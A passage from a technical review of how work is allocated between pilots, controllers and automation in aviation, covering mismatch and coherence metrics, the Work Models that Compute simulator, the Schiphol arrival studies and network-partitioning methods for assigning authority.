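Counting functions can also hide mismatches within a function. In the mostly manual allocation, the pilot has authority and responsibility for controlling waypoints, but the automation calculates the distance to the current waypoint and determines the phase of flight as part of that function. Both actions are mismatches. If we count the automation's entries in Johnson's tables wherever the pilot is responsible, the totals are 8, 5, 3 and 2, from the most to the least automated allocation. If the pilot is also responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed, the totals are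 17, 14, 10 and 9.

The right level of detail depends on the purpose. A count of functions is quicker to make and easier to discuss. A count of actions is closer to the definition of a mismatch, but it depends on how finely the analyst has divided the work. The analyst should use the same level for every design in a comparison.

The choice of agents also affects the number of mismatches counted. In the Schiphol study, Ijtsma and colleagues allocated eight blocks of work to either the air or the ground, and treated each flight crew and its flight management system as a single agent. A descent that the computer flies but the captain is responsible for therefore counts as having no mismatch.

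Their allocation table also shows why an analyst should record the direction of each mismatch. It combines five authority allocations with five responsibility allocations to give 25 designs, each with zero to eight mismatched blocks. In one design with a single mismatch, the crew controls the speed but the controller is responsible for it, so the monitoring falls to the controller. Another design also has one mismatch but reverses these roles, so the monitoring falls to the crew.

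### Scoring coherence

Johnson also scored each allocation's coherence as the percentage of the 21 functions that belong entirely to one agent, either the pilot or the automation.

| Allocation | Functions belonging to one agent | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 14 of 21 | 67% |
| Mostly automated | 15 of 21 | 71% |
| Mixed | 14 of 21 | 67% |
| Mostly manual | 16 of 21 | 76% |

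The highly automated allocation scored lower than the team had expected, given that it assigns nearly all the management of the flight path to one agent. The score suffered because communication is split. The automation receives the clearances, but the pilot still has to confirm them and respond when one controller hands the flight to another. In the mostly automated allocation, the pilot handles all the communication, which raises the coherence score and removes a mismatch.

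The two measures do not always improve together. Moving from the mostly automated to the mixed allocation removes another mismatch, because the pilot now manages the descent. But it also splits the closely connected jobs of managing the descent and the lateral route, and the coherence score falls back to 67%.

These scores are coarse. One function accounts for almost five percentage points, so the best and worst allocations differ by only two functions. The result also depends on how the analyst draws the hierarchy, and Johnson recommends using the scores only to compare allocations within the same model. The score can also count a function as belonging entirely to the automation even when the pilot has to monitor it, so a high score does not mean that the pilot has little to check.

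Other researchers have since used coherence as a design target. *A Computational Framework for Optimal Adaptive Function Allocation in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* combines coherence with task performance and mental workload to choose allocations for a simulated drone fleet delivering disaster relief.

### Why a low count can mean more work

To find out how much work each allocation created, the Georgia Tech team simulated 360 flights. It used a full factorial design, which runs every combination of the chosen settings:

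- the four allocations;
- three patterns of pilot attention;
- three limits on how many actions the pilot could handle at once (3, 7 or 50);
- ten versions of the flight.

One version of the flight was routine. Three had a late clearance to descend, three had an unexpected change of route, and three had a tailwind of 30, 50 or 80 knots. With a limit of 50 actions, the simulated pilot was never overloaded, so those runs show the full demand of each allocation.

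| Allocation | Johnson's mismatch count | Average pilot actions per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 3 | 543 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 544 |
| Mixed | 1 | 902 |
| Mostly manual | 0 | 773 |

The allocation with no mismatches by Johnson's count required 42% more pilot actions than the one with three. The pilot was busiest under the mixed allocation, because he or she had to set targets on the panel and monitor the flight management system.

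A mismatch count includes only work that one agent does and another, responsible agent must check. If a designer removes a mismatch by giving the function to the pilot, the pilot no longer has to check it but has to perform it, which may take more effort. Pritchett makes the related point in *Modelling the Work of the Flightdeck* that adding a team member can reduce each member's taskload while increasing the total work, because the members also have to coordinate.

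Counting actions treats a glance at the altitude and a long briefing as equal, so Johnson also added up how long the actions took. The highly automated allocation required about 1,607 seconds of pilot work per flight and the mixed allocation about 2,396, the only statistically significant difference in duration between any two allocations. The highly automated and mostly manual allocations did not differ significantly in the number of actions or their total duration. Johnson concludes that automation changed the kind of work more than it reduced the amount.

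The significance tests provide little evidence about real flights. The team chose the settings and ran each combination once, so the variation in the results comes from those choices and not from differences among pilots. The averages would have been different if the team had included more tailwinds or fewer late clearances.

### Monitoring under pressure

In the two most automated allocations, the pilot mostly monitored. Mismatches also required more monitoring, such as confirming the target altitude or checking progress towards the next waypoint, in these allocations than in the others.

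The three patterns of attention come from safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who calls them cognitive control modes. In strategic mode, the simulated pilot looks ahead and times checks to catch problems early. In tactical mode, the pilot makes most checks at regular intervals, as in a routine scan of the instruments. In opportunistic mode, the least attentive of the three, the pilot reacts to immediate needs and makes only the most essential checks.

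The opportunistic pilot dropped all the monitoring that the mismatches required. Even in strategic mode, a pilot who reached the limit on simultaneous actions dropped some of it. These results illustrate the serious possibility that an allocation depends on checks that a busy pilot drops.

However, the team built much of this result into the model. It specified that an opportunistic pilot would monitor only altitude and descent airspeed. It also gave most monitoring actions a lower priority than other work, so an overloaded pilot would delay or interrupt them first. The simulation calculates how much monitoring is lost under these rules, but it cannot show whether real pilots follow them.

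The finding that the opportunistic pilot dropped *all* the mismatch monitoring also depends on the certification assumption. In the two most automated allocations, the checks on altitude and descent airspeed belong to functions for which Johnson makes the automation responsible, so they do not count as mismatch monitoring. If the pilot is responsible for those functions, the opportunistic pilot still does some of the mismatch monitoring, because these checks are then part of it.

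The team also did not directly measure the harm from a missed check. None of the scenarios included an equipment fault or a wrongly programmed route for the pilot to discover. An analyst could measure this harm by adding a wrong waypoint to some flights and recording whether the simulated pilot finds it in time to correct it.

### The mismatch count among eight metrics

The mismatch count is one of eight metrics that the team developed. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh later presented the set in a journal article, *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), using the same example of an airliner's descent:

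| Metric | What the flight-deck study measured |
|---|---|
| Workload | Number and duration of the pilot's actions |
| Mismatches | Mismatched functions and the monitoring they cause |
| Coherence | How far each agent's functions form a whole |
| Interruptions | How often the automation breaks into a checklist or briefing |
| Boundary conditions | Time the automation spends outside the conditions it can handle |
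| Adaptation | Whether the allocation suits different patterns of pilot attention |
| Stability | Share of the pilot's actions that the pilot did not predict |
| Mission performance | Thrust used, time to land and broken air traffic restrictions |

The article warns that these metrics may conflict, so designers need to examine them together. For example, the automation interrupted the pilot's procedures about once per flight in the mixed and mostly manual allocations, but only about once every five flights in the other two. A designer who looked only at mismatches would have missed this disadvantage of the more manual designs. However, the pilot could predict a larger share of the work in those designs.

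The best allocation also depended on what went wrong. In a tailwind, the more automated allocations broke fewer altitude and speed restrictions, because the flight management system adjusted its targets continuously. After a late clearance to descend, the more manual allocations did better, because the pilot could command a steeper descent directly.

The late descent also shows how a mismatch can become more serious when the pilot lacks information. In the two most automated allocations, a limit programmed into the flight management system kept the aircraft from descending quickly enough. The pilot was responsible for the vertical profile and could override the limit, but the team assumed that the pilot would not notice it and so would not know that a correction was necessary. The aircraft spent an average of 621 and 650 seconds more than 400 feet from its planned descent path in these two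 allocations, compared with about 435 seconds in each of the others. The size of the effect depends on the assumption about what the pilot notices, which the team did not test with real crews.

### How well the count has held up

Johnson's mismatch metric consists of the number of mismatched functions and the number of extra teamwork actions that result. An analyst can count these on paper or during a simulation. The team expected both numbers to be highest in the highly automated allocation and to fall as the pilot took over more of the work. The results broadly matched, and Johnson treats this as evidence that the metric captures the problem.

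This is weak validation, because the result follows largely from how the team set up the test. The pilot was responsible for everything except the three basic control functions, so each additional function given to the automation had to create another mismatch. The team also specified which monitoring actions each mismatch would require. The test confirms that the method can distinguish between allocations and that its two parts are consistent with each other, but it provides no independent evidence that pilots are more likely to miss an error when the count is higher.

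The simulation's model of the autoflight system had better support because earlier studies with human participants had used and validated it. The simulated pilot was much simpler than a real one, staying in one mode of attention for the whole flight and never forgetting a task after an interruption. Johnson recommends comparing the metrics with results from real operations or from simulator trials with human pilots.

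## Simulating the monitoring work that mismatches create

Counting mismatches on paper shows who has to check whose work, but not how often the checks occur or whether several are due at once. In an arrival, both depend on the traffic. A crew using interval management changes speed when the aircraft ahead does, so the number of speed changes, and of checks on them, can be determined only by looking at how several flights interact. Researchers at Georgia Tech developed a simulator, Work Models that Compute, that can estimate this monitoring work.

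The simulator, Work Models that Compute, defines tasks separately from the agents and uses an allocation to assign them. The designer can change the allocation without changing the tasks, even during a run. In older air traffic simulations, each pilot or controller model contained its own tasks, so a designer who wanted to move a task from one to the other had to reprogram both. *Work models that compute to describe multiagent concepts of operation* (2014) demonstrates the method on the division of work between a flight crew and an autoflight system.

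### How the simulator runs

The simulator stores the state of the world as resources, each a single value such as an aircraft's altitude or the speed a controller has commanded. An action reads, or "gets", some resources, makes a calculation, and changes, or "sets", others. For example, the action that commands a descent speed gets the aircraft's altitude and its distance to the runway, then sets the commanded airspeed.

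Each action also calculates when it should next run. The model of the aircraft's physics runs every 0.01 seconds, while the action that starts the descent runs once per aircraft. Other actions predict when something will need attention. Suppose the landing gear should come down at 2,000 feet. An aircraft at 5,000 feet that cannot descend faster than 1,500 feet per minute needs at least two minutes to reach that altitude, so the gear action can wait two minutes before it checks again. Pritchett, Christmann and Bigelow describe a worst-case estimate of this kind in *A Simulation Engine to Predict Multi-Agent Work in Complex, Dynamic, Heterogeneous Systems*. The checks become more frequent as the event gets closer, and the computer spends little time on checks that could not find anything.

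Actions run at different times, so one action may need a value that another has not updated recently. The simulator therefore records when each value last changed, and each action has a limit on how old its information may be. If a value is too old, the simulator first runs the action that updates it.

A run repeats these steps:

1. Sort the actions by the time at which each should next run.
2. Move the clock to the earliest of those times.
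3. Give that action to the agent with authority for it, which carries it out.
4. Check which agent is responsible for the action. If it is a different agent, create a monitoring action and schedule it immediately.
5. Put the original action back in the list at its next time.
6. Stop if the scenario has ended, and otherwise start again.

Bhattacharyya describes the fourth step as an extension of the original software. It saves the analyst from writing out the monitoring actions for every allocation by hand. *Modeling the monitoring inherent within aviation function allocations* (Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2016) presents this automatic detection as a way to compare many designs. Because the responsible agent receives both authority and responsibility for the new monitoring action, that action is not itself a mismatch, and the simulator does not create another action to monitor it.

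The simulator logs each agent's taskload and information transfers. Suppose a controller commands a speed of 220 knots. The crew has authority for entering the speed into the autoflight system, but the controller is responsible for the entry. The command adds one action to the controller's taskload and triggers the crew's entry, which adds one to the crew's. Because the entry uses a speed that the controller set, the simulator also records an information transfer. It then creates a check for the controller, which adds another action and another transfer. The simulator therefore records three actions and two transfers, while a chart of authority alone would show two actions and one transfer.

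In the Schiphol study, the check is a placeholder. It adds to the controller's count but does not compare the speed entered with the speed commanded, so it cannot find an error.

### The Schiphol runs

*Computational Assessment of Different Air-Ground Function Allocations* (IJtsma, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) compared ten ways of allocating authority in a simulated Schiphol arrival but left out monitoring. IJtsma and colleagues then added responsibility and the monitoring it creates to the simulation. Bhattacharyya's thesis gives the fullest account of this second study, with 52 runs.

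The simulation has three flight crews and one controller. Aircraft 1 arrives from the west, and aircraft 2 and 3 arrive from the east. In normal traffic, aircraft 1 joins the queue between the other two. In the disrupted version, aircraft 1 needs to land first, as a medical flight might, and the other two fly a longer path to let it go ahead.

The controller has all eight functional blocks of work in allocation 1. Each later allocation moves one or more blocks to the crews, who have all eight in allocation 5.

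| Functional block | Example of an action | Allocations that give it to the crews |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical profile control | Start the descent | 2 to 5 |
| Aircraft configuration management | Extend the flaps | 2 to 5 |
| Lateral control | Turn towards a waypoint | 2 to 5 |
| Speed control | Enter the commanded speed | 3 to 5 |
| Lateral profile management | Choose the next waypoint | 4 and 5 |
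| Vertical profile management | Clear the aircraft to descend | 5 only |
| Speed management | Calculate the speed to command | 5 only |
| Off-nominal situation management | Decide the landing order | 5 only |

The same five patterns apply to responsibility. Running each of the 25 combined designs in normal and disrupted traffic gives 50 runs.

The last two runs tested a deliberately incoherent design, once in each kind of traffic. The design divides the actions within a block between air and ground. For example, the crew has to wait for the controller to calculate the distance to the runway before starting the descent. It also makes every action a mismatch, so one side always has to check the other.

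### How much work the mismatches added

Changing who had authority moved work between the controller and the crews without changing the total. Mismatches increased the total because each one created checks. In the most extreme designs, one side performed every action and the other was responsible for every outcome, so there were as many checks as original actions and the total work doubled.

Bhattacharyya does not state the total in the text, but it can be estimated from a later optimisation of the same arrival, which limited taskload to 850 actions, midway between the original total and half of it. If 850 is three-quarters of the total, the arrival required about 1,130 actions.

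The simulated arrival lasts about 800 seconds, so the rate is about 1.4 actions per second. A controller who was responsible for all of the actions but performed none would have to make about 1.4 checks per second for over 13 minutes. No person could do this, and many of the actions are repeated calculations that software would normally perform.

The earlier, authority-only study shows how much taskload figures depend on what is counted. IJtsma and colleagues excluded three frequent calculations: the spacing speed, the distance to the runway and the distance to the next waypoint. With these excluded, the controller had only about ten actions in 800 seconds in the three allocations that demanded the least of the controller. The researchers worried that a controller with so little to do might disengage from the task. However, the study did not model responsibility. If the controller were still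 responsible for the spacing and the landing order, much of this apparently free time would go to monitoring.

The disruption also created work for people who had not caused it. When the crews did most of the work, the extra load fell mainly on aircraft 2, which had to fly a longer path, rather than on the aircraft that needed priority. Aircraft 3 was affected much less. When the controller did most of the work, the extra load fell on the controller.

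### Information and timing

Without monitoring, the need for information instead peaked when air and ground each did a substantial share of the work, because each side then depended on values set by the other. An agent that does everything already has the information it needs. Dividing the work evenly to relieve a busy controller may therefore create a communication problem.

Monitoring also required information. In the design where the controller performed every action and the crews were responsible for all of them, the crews needed no information to act, but they needed more for monitoring than they needed for their own work in some of the other designs. Bhattacharyya describes these results as "more notional" than the others because they depend on the assumption that each check requires exactly one information transfer.

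The incoherent design also greatly increased the need for information. It both split up related actions and created a mismatch for every action, so the thesis results cannot show how much each contributed. The authority-only study is a cleaner comparison because it included a similar split but no monitoring. With that split, the controller needed three times as much information as in the next most demanding allocation. Every agent's taskload looked reasonable, so a designer who checked only the amount of work would have missed the problem.

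Totals can also hide short periods of intense work. In one combination of authority and responsibility that Ijtsma and colleagues plotted over time, the controller's taskload peaked between 350 and 480 seconds. Heavy monitoring began at about 100, 180 and 480 seconds, the last time just as the peak was ending, when a real controller might still have been catching up.

The crews' monitoring was also uneven. Bhattacharyya examined a design in which the controller entered the speeds and chose the waypoints, but the crews were responsible for both. The checks were spread through the flight for aircraft 1, but for aircraft 2 and 3 they came in clusters when interval management required the aircraft to slow down. A crew most needs to know that the speed is correct when the aircraft is slowing down, but that is also when it has the most to check.

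These time traces can help a designer decide how to supply the information. If most of a crew's checks come within a minute of each other, a display that updates automatically may be more practical than a series of radio calls. The designer could also try to spread the work out, such as by assigning the landing order earlier.

### A formula for the load on each agent

The published studies do not give a formula for an agent's load, but a simple one follows from the simulator's rules:

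**Load = P + m × Q**

P is the number of actions the agent performs. Q is the number of actions that the agent is responsible for but another agent performs. The multiplier m is the average number of checks per action, which is 1 in the Schiphol study.

In this example, the eight blocks contain 3, 6, 8, 20, 8, 2, 20 and 3 actions, in the order of the table above. These numbers are invented, chosen to add up to 70. The example combines authority allocation 2 with responsibility allocation 4.

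The crews perform the first three blocks, so their P is 3 + 6 + 8 = 17. The controller performs the other 53 actions. The crews are also responsible for speed control and lateral profile management, which the controller performs, so their Q is 20 + 8 = 28. The controller is not responsible for anything that the crews perform. With one check per action, the loads are:

- crews: 17 + 28 = 45;
- controller: 53 + 0 = 53.

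If we swap the two allocations, the crews perform 45 actions and have nothing else to check. The controller performs 25 actions and checks 28, for a total of 53. The loads are the same as before, but the crews have exchanged 28 checks for 28 actions.

In this example, the simulation also shows that designs with the same number of mismatched blocks can create different amounts of monitoring work. Authority allocation 2 with responsibility allocation 3 has one mismatched block, speed control, and creates 20 checks. Authority allocation 3 with responsibility allocation 4 also has one, lateral profile management, but creates only 8.

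### Does responsibility matter more than authority?

Ijtsma and colleagues conclude that responsibility affects the total demand on an agent more than authority does. The formula does not support this under their own assumption of one check per action. Using the invented counts, the crews' combined load in all 25 designs would be:

| | Responsibility 1 | Responsibility 2 | Responsibility 3 | Responsibility 4 | Responsibility 5 |
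|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority 1** | 0 | 17 | 37 | 45 | 70 |
| **Authority 2** | 17 | 17 | 37 | 45 | 70 |
| **Authority 3** | 37 | 37 | 37 | 45 | 70 |
| **Authority 4** | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 70 |
| **Authority 5** | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The table is symmetrical, so moving down a column has the same effect as moving along the matching row. The symmetry does not depend on the invented numbers. When m is 1, an action adds one to an agent's load if the agent performs it, is responsible for it, or both, so swapping authority and responsibility does not change the load.

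The result changes if people check less often. With one check for every two actions, m is 0.5:

| Design | Crews' load | Controller's load |
|---|---|---|
| Authority 2, responsibility 4 | 17 + 14 = 31 | 53 |
| Authority 4, responsibility 2 | 45 | 25 + 14 = 39 |

Now it matters who performs the work, because performing an action takes more effort than being responsible for it.

We can derive the general rule from a single action. Giving an agent authority for the action adds 1 to the agent's load if the agent was not already responsible for it, but only 1 − m if it was, because the agent no longer has to check someone else's work. Giving an agent responsibility adds m if another agent performs the action and nothing if the agent performs it itself.

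Let p be the share of the five allocations that give the action to the agent. This share is the same for authority and responsibility because both use the same five patterns. The average effect of authority is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − m), or 1 − pm. The average effect of responsibility is (1 − p) × m, or m − pm. The difference between them is 1 − m, so authority has the larger average effect when m, the number of checks per action, is below one. The two effects are equal when m is one, and responsibility has the larger effect above that.

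The formula agrees with the other published taskload results. It keeps the total number of original actions constant, and it doubles the total taskload when one side performs everything and the other is responsible for everything. It disagrees only with the conclusion about responsibility. Some of the results seem to support that conclusion, which may explain it. For example, if the controller is responsible for everything, the controller's load is 70 however much authority the crews receive. But a controller who performs everything also has a load of 70, whoever is responsible.

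A narrower conclusion is well supported. Moving work from the controller to the crews may not relieve the controller if responsibility stays on the ground. If each action requires one check, a controller responsible for all 70 actions would have the same load after handing them all to the crews. If every two actions require one check, the load would fall only by half, to 35.

### What the counts leave out

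The multiplier m is the weakest part of the calculation. A person would probably not check every recalculation of a spacing speed, but might watch an entire descent after the single action that started it. Counting one check per action can therefore overstate the monitoring of frequent calculations and understate the monitoring of rare but important actions. Bhattacharyya notes that some monitoring must be continuous because nobody knows in advance when the other agent will fail.

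An analyst can improve the estimate by using a different value of m for each block. In the first design above, suppose the crews check a quarter of the 20 speed entries and all eight actions in lateral profile management. Their load would be 17 + 5 + 8 = 30, compared with 45 when they check everything. The analyst would still need evidence for these values from operating procedures or from watching people do similar work.

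Weighting all actions equally is another problem, as it was in Johnson's count of pilot actions. Deciding the landing order affects three aircraft, but it adds the same amount to an agent's taskload as entering a speed.

The simulated agents also act immediately, make no mistakes, forget nothing and can have any number of actions waiting. The simulator can show that a controller has ten things to do in the same few seconds, but the simulated controller does them all on time. In Johnson's flight-deck study, by contrast, simulated pilots who reached their limit dropped some of their monitoring.

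It makes sense to start with perfect agents because, if an arrival still fails, the fault must be in the concept of operations or the allocation, and better training will not fix it. IJtsma and colleagues make this argument for using the method early, when designers can still change the concept cheaply.

However, because the agents are perfect, system performance cannot vary between allocations. Within each traffic scenario, the aircraft flew the same paths with the same spacing, whether the monitoring load was zero or as large as the original work. The 52 runs therefore provide no evidence that any design is safer than another. They also leave out the work of correcting a mistake, which may require the responsible agent to intervene and redo the action.

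### Later simulations

Later work has applied the method to new operations and added some of what the Schiphol study lacked. In 2019, *Computational Methodology for the Allocation of Work and Interaction in Human-Robot Teams* extended it to cover how people and robots should interact as well as who should do what. The paper starts team design from the dependencies between tasks, because interdependent tasks form natural clusters.

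*A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2025) goes further by treating coordination itself as work. Its Joint Strategy Analysis Toolkit represents a shared operation as a network of functions and the resources they use. Some of these resources exist only because agents work together, such as an operator's awareness of a robot's battery level. The network also includes the functions needed to keep that awareness up to date. It therefore models some of what monitoring involves, whereas the Schiphol study used an empty placeholder.

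The toolkit records each agent's competency, authority and responsibility for a function. Authority here means permission to perform the function, whereas in the Schiphol study it means assignment to it. An analyst who combines the two methods has to distinguish these meanings, because several agents may have permission to do something that only one of them does. IJtsma and Hargis (revised November 2026) demonstrate the toolkit on a disaster-response robot. They intend it for exploring designs, not for verifying or validating them.

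A study of air taxis addresses the missing delays. At Ohio State University's Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab (CSEL), Abhinay Paladugu, Alicia Fernandes and Martijn IJtsma used Work Models that Compute to examine emergency procedures for urban air mobility (short, low-altitude flights over cities). Their scenario has five aircraft near Dallas, two of them flown by remote pilots. One of these two loses its control link, so its pilot can no longer command it.

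The team compared four responses. The aircraft could continue to its destination or divert to another landing site, and in each case the surrounding traffic could keep to its plans or reroute. Each action now had a duration based on expert estimates. The agents still started their actions immediately and made no errors, but the delays alone caused problems.

The aircraft's automation began its emergency plan 20 seconds after detecting the lost link. The people on the ground still had to confirm the problem, inform one another and agree on new routes. In one run, another aircraft was supposed to wait at a certain point, but it had flown past by the time everyone had accepted the plan. This created a possible conflict at the landing site, and the aircraft had to go around.

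The timing of the failure also mattered. When the link failed close to the point where the aircraft would choose its landing site, the aircraft turned and began its landing sequence before the site received any warning. Another aircraft was already approaching, and the two came too close together. Unlike the Schiphol runs, these simulations could show that an allocation produced a worse outcome, because in them an action could come too late.

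Rerouting the other traffic caused more peaks in taskload than leaving it alone. But if the aircraft without a link continued as planned, it could stay in the airspace longer with nobody able to control it. The simulation showed this trade-off but did not establish which risk was greater. CSEL likewise presents the method as a way to discover problems, not to validate a system.

The study also shows a weakness in judging a design by its number of checks. The simulator normally created a monitoring action for a person when the automation acted, but the team exempted some minor actions, such as heading changes. The team also exempted the emergency plan of the aircraft that had lost its link, because the remote pilot had no way to monitor it. The pilot's monitoring count was therefore lower just when the pilot could no longer intervene. An analyst who sees few checks in a simulation has to find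 out whether the responsible person has little to monitor or is unable to monitor it.

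## Assigning the work when responsibility is already fixed

The Schiphol simulations compared allocations that the researchers had drawn up in advance. If every one of them overloads somebody, the designer needs a way to generate new ones, and often can change only who does the work, not who is responsible for it. For example, a rule may settle who is responsible for the distance between two aircraft but leave open who calculates their speeds. In chapter 4 of the thesis, Bhattacharyya addresses how to choose who carries out each action when responsibility for all of them is already fixed.

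### The work as a network

The method represents the arrival as a network. Each action is a node, weighted by the number of times it runs. Two nodes are linked if one action uses a value the other sets, and the link is weighted by how often this happens. The weights come from a single simulator run in normal traffic. One run is enough because moving an action from the air to the ground does not change its weight.

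The Schiphol network has 25 nodes covering nine kinds of action, such as choosing a waypoint or entering a speed, with a separate node for each aircraft that needs the action. To allocate authority, the designer divides the nodes into two groups, air and ground. A link between the groups represents information that has to pass between a cockpit and the controller.

Monitoring nodes exist only where there is a mismatch, so the network changes as the designer tries different ways of dividing the work.

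Bhattacharyya describes the objective in words. It can be written in symbols, with aᵢ for the side that performs action i and rᵢ for the side responsible for it. The information passed between air and ground is then:

**T = Σ wᵢⱼ [aᵢ ≠ aⱼ] + Σ cᵢ [aᵢ ≠ rᵢ]**

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first sum measures the communication that the work itself requires. It covers every pair of linked actions, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between them. The second sum measures the communication that mismatches add. It covers every action, and cᵢ is the number of values that have to cross between the two sides for someone to check that action.

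The size of cᵢ depends on how thorough the checks are. Under basic monitoring, the responsible side looks at one indicator each time the action runs, so cᵢ is the number of runs. Under complete monitoring, the check has links as heavy as the action's, because the monitor reads and sets as many values. Bhattacharyya treats the two as lower and upper bounds on monitoring, but does not specify which the results use.

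### Three actions and eight allocations

Suppose an operation consists of three actions. P is choosing the next waypoint, Q is steering towards it, and R is recalculating the spacing speed. P and Q each run 10 times and R runs 20 times. The link between P and Q has a weight of 10, the link between Q and R has a weight of 2, and P and R have no link. The ground is responsible for all three. These numbers are invented, but they are small enough to show every possible allocation, here with basic monitoring:

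| Actions the air performs | Ground's direct work | Air's direct work | Ground's checks | Ground's total | Values passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| P | 30 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Q | 30 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 22 |
| R | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 22 |
| P and Q | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 22 |
| P and R | 10 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 42 |
| Q and R | 10 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| P, Q and R | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

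Giving R to the air does not reduce the controller's total work. It balances the direct work at 20 actions each, but the ground must then make 20 checks, so its total stays at 40, as it does in every row.

The air is responsible for nothing, so its total is only the work it performs. The two totals are equal only in the last row, where the air does everything and the ground checks everything. Requiring equal workloads would therefore produce a design in which every action is a mismatch.

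This extreme result depends on assuming one check per action. Let W be the total number of actions, x the number the air performs and m the number of checks per action, as in the earlier load formula. The ground's total is W − x + mx and the air's is x. They are equal when x = W/(2 − m). With one check for every two actions, the air would have to perform two-thirds of the work, and all of that work would be mismatched. Even if the ground hardly ever checked, the air would need to perform about half.

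Complete monitoring, which is modelled on an action's links, can need fewer values than basic monitoring. In the example, R runs 20 times but has a link weight of only 2. Complete monitoring therefore gives an upper bound only for actions that, on average, exchange at least one value with another action each time they run.

### Sixty cases

Bhattacharyya ran the search with two opposite objectives, minimising and maximising the information passed. Each objective was combined with the five responsibility allocations from the Schiphol study and with six conditions on taskload, giving 60 cases:

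- no condition;
- equal direct work for air and ground;
- equal monitoring;
- equal total work;
- no more than 850 direct actions for the ground;
- no more than 550 monitoring actions for the ground.

Each cap is halfway between the ground's load with no condition and its load in the corresponding balanced case. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the better solutions in a pool of candidates, searched for the best allocation in each case.

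When one side was responsible for everything and taskload was unconstrained, minimising transfer gave that side all the authority as well, so nobody had to pass or check anything.

Minimising transfer does not always remove mismatches. In the third responsibility allocation, the search gave every action to the ground, even though the crews are responsible for four of the eight blocks of work, including entering speeds and steering towards waypoints. The three-action example shows how this can happen. If the crew is responsible for Q and the ground for P and R, matching authority to responsibility breaks both of Q's links and passes 12 values. Leaving Q with the ground requires only 10 checks, so the allocation that passes the least information contains a mismatch.

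That result also shows that the search does not take capability into account. Entering a speed means setting the aircraft's autoflight system, which a controller today cannot do from the ground. The search can therefore produce assignments that fail Feigh and Pritchett's first requirement, and a designer would have to rule these out before starting it.

Capping the ground's direct work does not necessarily limit the controller's total work. When the ground was responsible for everything, the cap of 850 moved some actions to the air, but the ground had to check each one. Under the rule of one check per action, the controller's total work did not fall. Balancing total work gave the ground much more monitoring than the other conditions did when the ground held most of the responsibility.

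When one side was responsible for everything and there was no condition on taskload, maximising transfer instead gave all the authority to the other side. Because all the direct work was then on one side, only monitoring information passed between them. Across the 30 cases, average transfer was nearly three times as high as when it was minimised. Total taskload was also higher, entirely because of monitoring.

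Dividing the actions between air and ground can produce more transfer than complete separation. In the three-action example, complete separation passes 40 values, while giving P and R to the air and leaving Q on the ground passes 42. The ground no longer has to check Q, which saves 10 values, but breaking Q's two links adds 12.

### Less communication or more cross-checking

If air and ground exchange little information, a cyberattack or failed data link disrupts less of the operation, because each side already has most of what it needs. If they exchange a lot, more than one agent knows what is happening and can correct a mistake. *Synthesis of allocations of authority in air traffic concepts of operation* (Bhattacharyya and Pritchett, 2016) presents the method with the aim of reducing exchange. The thesis adds the aim of increasing it and concludes that the best allocation depends on what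 the designer wants from the operation.

The first objective corresponds closely to its purpose, because a value that does not need to cross between air and ground cannot arrive late or corrupted. The second is a poor measure of cross-checking, because the total includes ordinary dependencies as well as checks. In the allocation that passes 42 values, 12 are values that one action needs from another, and these make the work more fragile without giving anyone a second look at it. Like the taskload counts, the total does not reflect how important each check is.

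A designer who wants redundancy would do better to choose the actions that deserve a second check, require a mismatch for those, and minimise the rest of the communication. This requires little change to the search, since it only means fixing the authority for a few nodes. Whether the redundancy is worthwhile is a separate decision.

The network also has nodes for monitoring but none for intervening. IJtsma and Hargis's model of a disaster-response robot and its remote operator has separate functions for monitoring the robot, projecting what it will do next and intervening to redirect it. A designer who leaves out the intervening function can see that the operator has no way to act on what the other two provide.

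The case study compares designs by their modularity, which is high when most links fall within one agent's role. Lower modularity is expected to mean more coordination. If the roles followed the natural clusters in the work, the score would be 0.285. But the robot and the operator already have fixed authority for some functions, and the best score from dividing the other three between them is 0.082. The score falls to −0.163 if the operator plans the path while the robot locates obstacles and works out its own position, because planning depends on both. The study defines roles only by competency and authority, so it does not show how accountability would change these scores.

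### Whether the search found the best answers

A genetic algorithm can stop at a good allocation without finding the best one, and its output does not show whether the allocation is the best. An exact method exists for part of the problem. *Multiprocessor Scheduling with the Aid of Network Flow Algorithms* (1977) shows how to efficiently divide a program's modules between two processors so that the processors communicate as little as possible.

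The same idea works for minimising transfer under basic monitoring with no condition on taskload. The designer adds one node for the air and one for the ground, then links each action to the side responsible for it. The link's weight is the number of checks the action would need. Network flow algorithms find the set of links with the lowest total weight that must be cut to separate the two added nodes. The actions still connected to the air node go to the air, and the others go to the ground.

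Balancing the work makes the problem much harder. *More Recent Advances in (Hyper)Graph Partitioning* (Çatalyürek, Devine and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods for dividing a network into groups of similar weight while cutting as few links as possible. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Practitioners therefore use approximate methods, and exact solvers can handle only very small networks.

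The Schiphol network is small enough to check every possible allocation. Its 25 actions can be divided between two sides in 2²⁵ ways, or about 33.6 million. A computer that evaluated a million allocations per second would try them all in 34 seconds and finish all 60 cases in about half an hour, and each answer would be guaranteed to be the best. The approximate search becomes necessary only for larger networks, because each added action doubles the number of allocations. At the same speed, 40 actions would take almost 13 days and 50 would take about 36 years.

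Two results give a specific reason to run the exhaustive check. When the ground is responsible for everything and total work must be equal, the only allocation that meets the condition exactly is for the air to do everything, so minimising and maximising transfer should give the same answer. Bhattacharyya reports that allocation for the maximising case, but for the minimising case the thesis lists several actions that stay with the ground, including choosing waypoints and entering speeds for aircraft 1. Either the search accepted some imbalance, which the thesis does not mention, or the search failed to find the only exact solution. The broad contrast between the two objectives is too large to depend on this discrepancy, but a designer should recalculate any individual allocation from the results before adopting it.

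The weights add further uncertainty because they come from one normal arrival, and a disruption like the priority landing would change how often some actions run. They are also totals for the whole flight, so the search cannot account for short peaks in the work.

### Different sides for different aircraft
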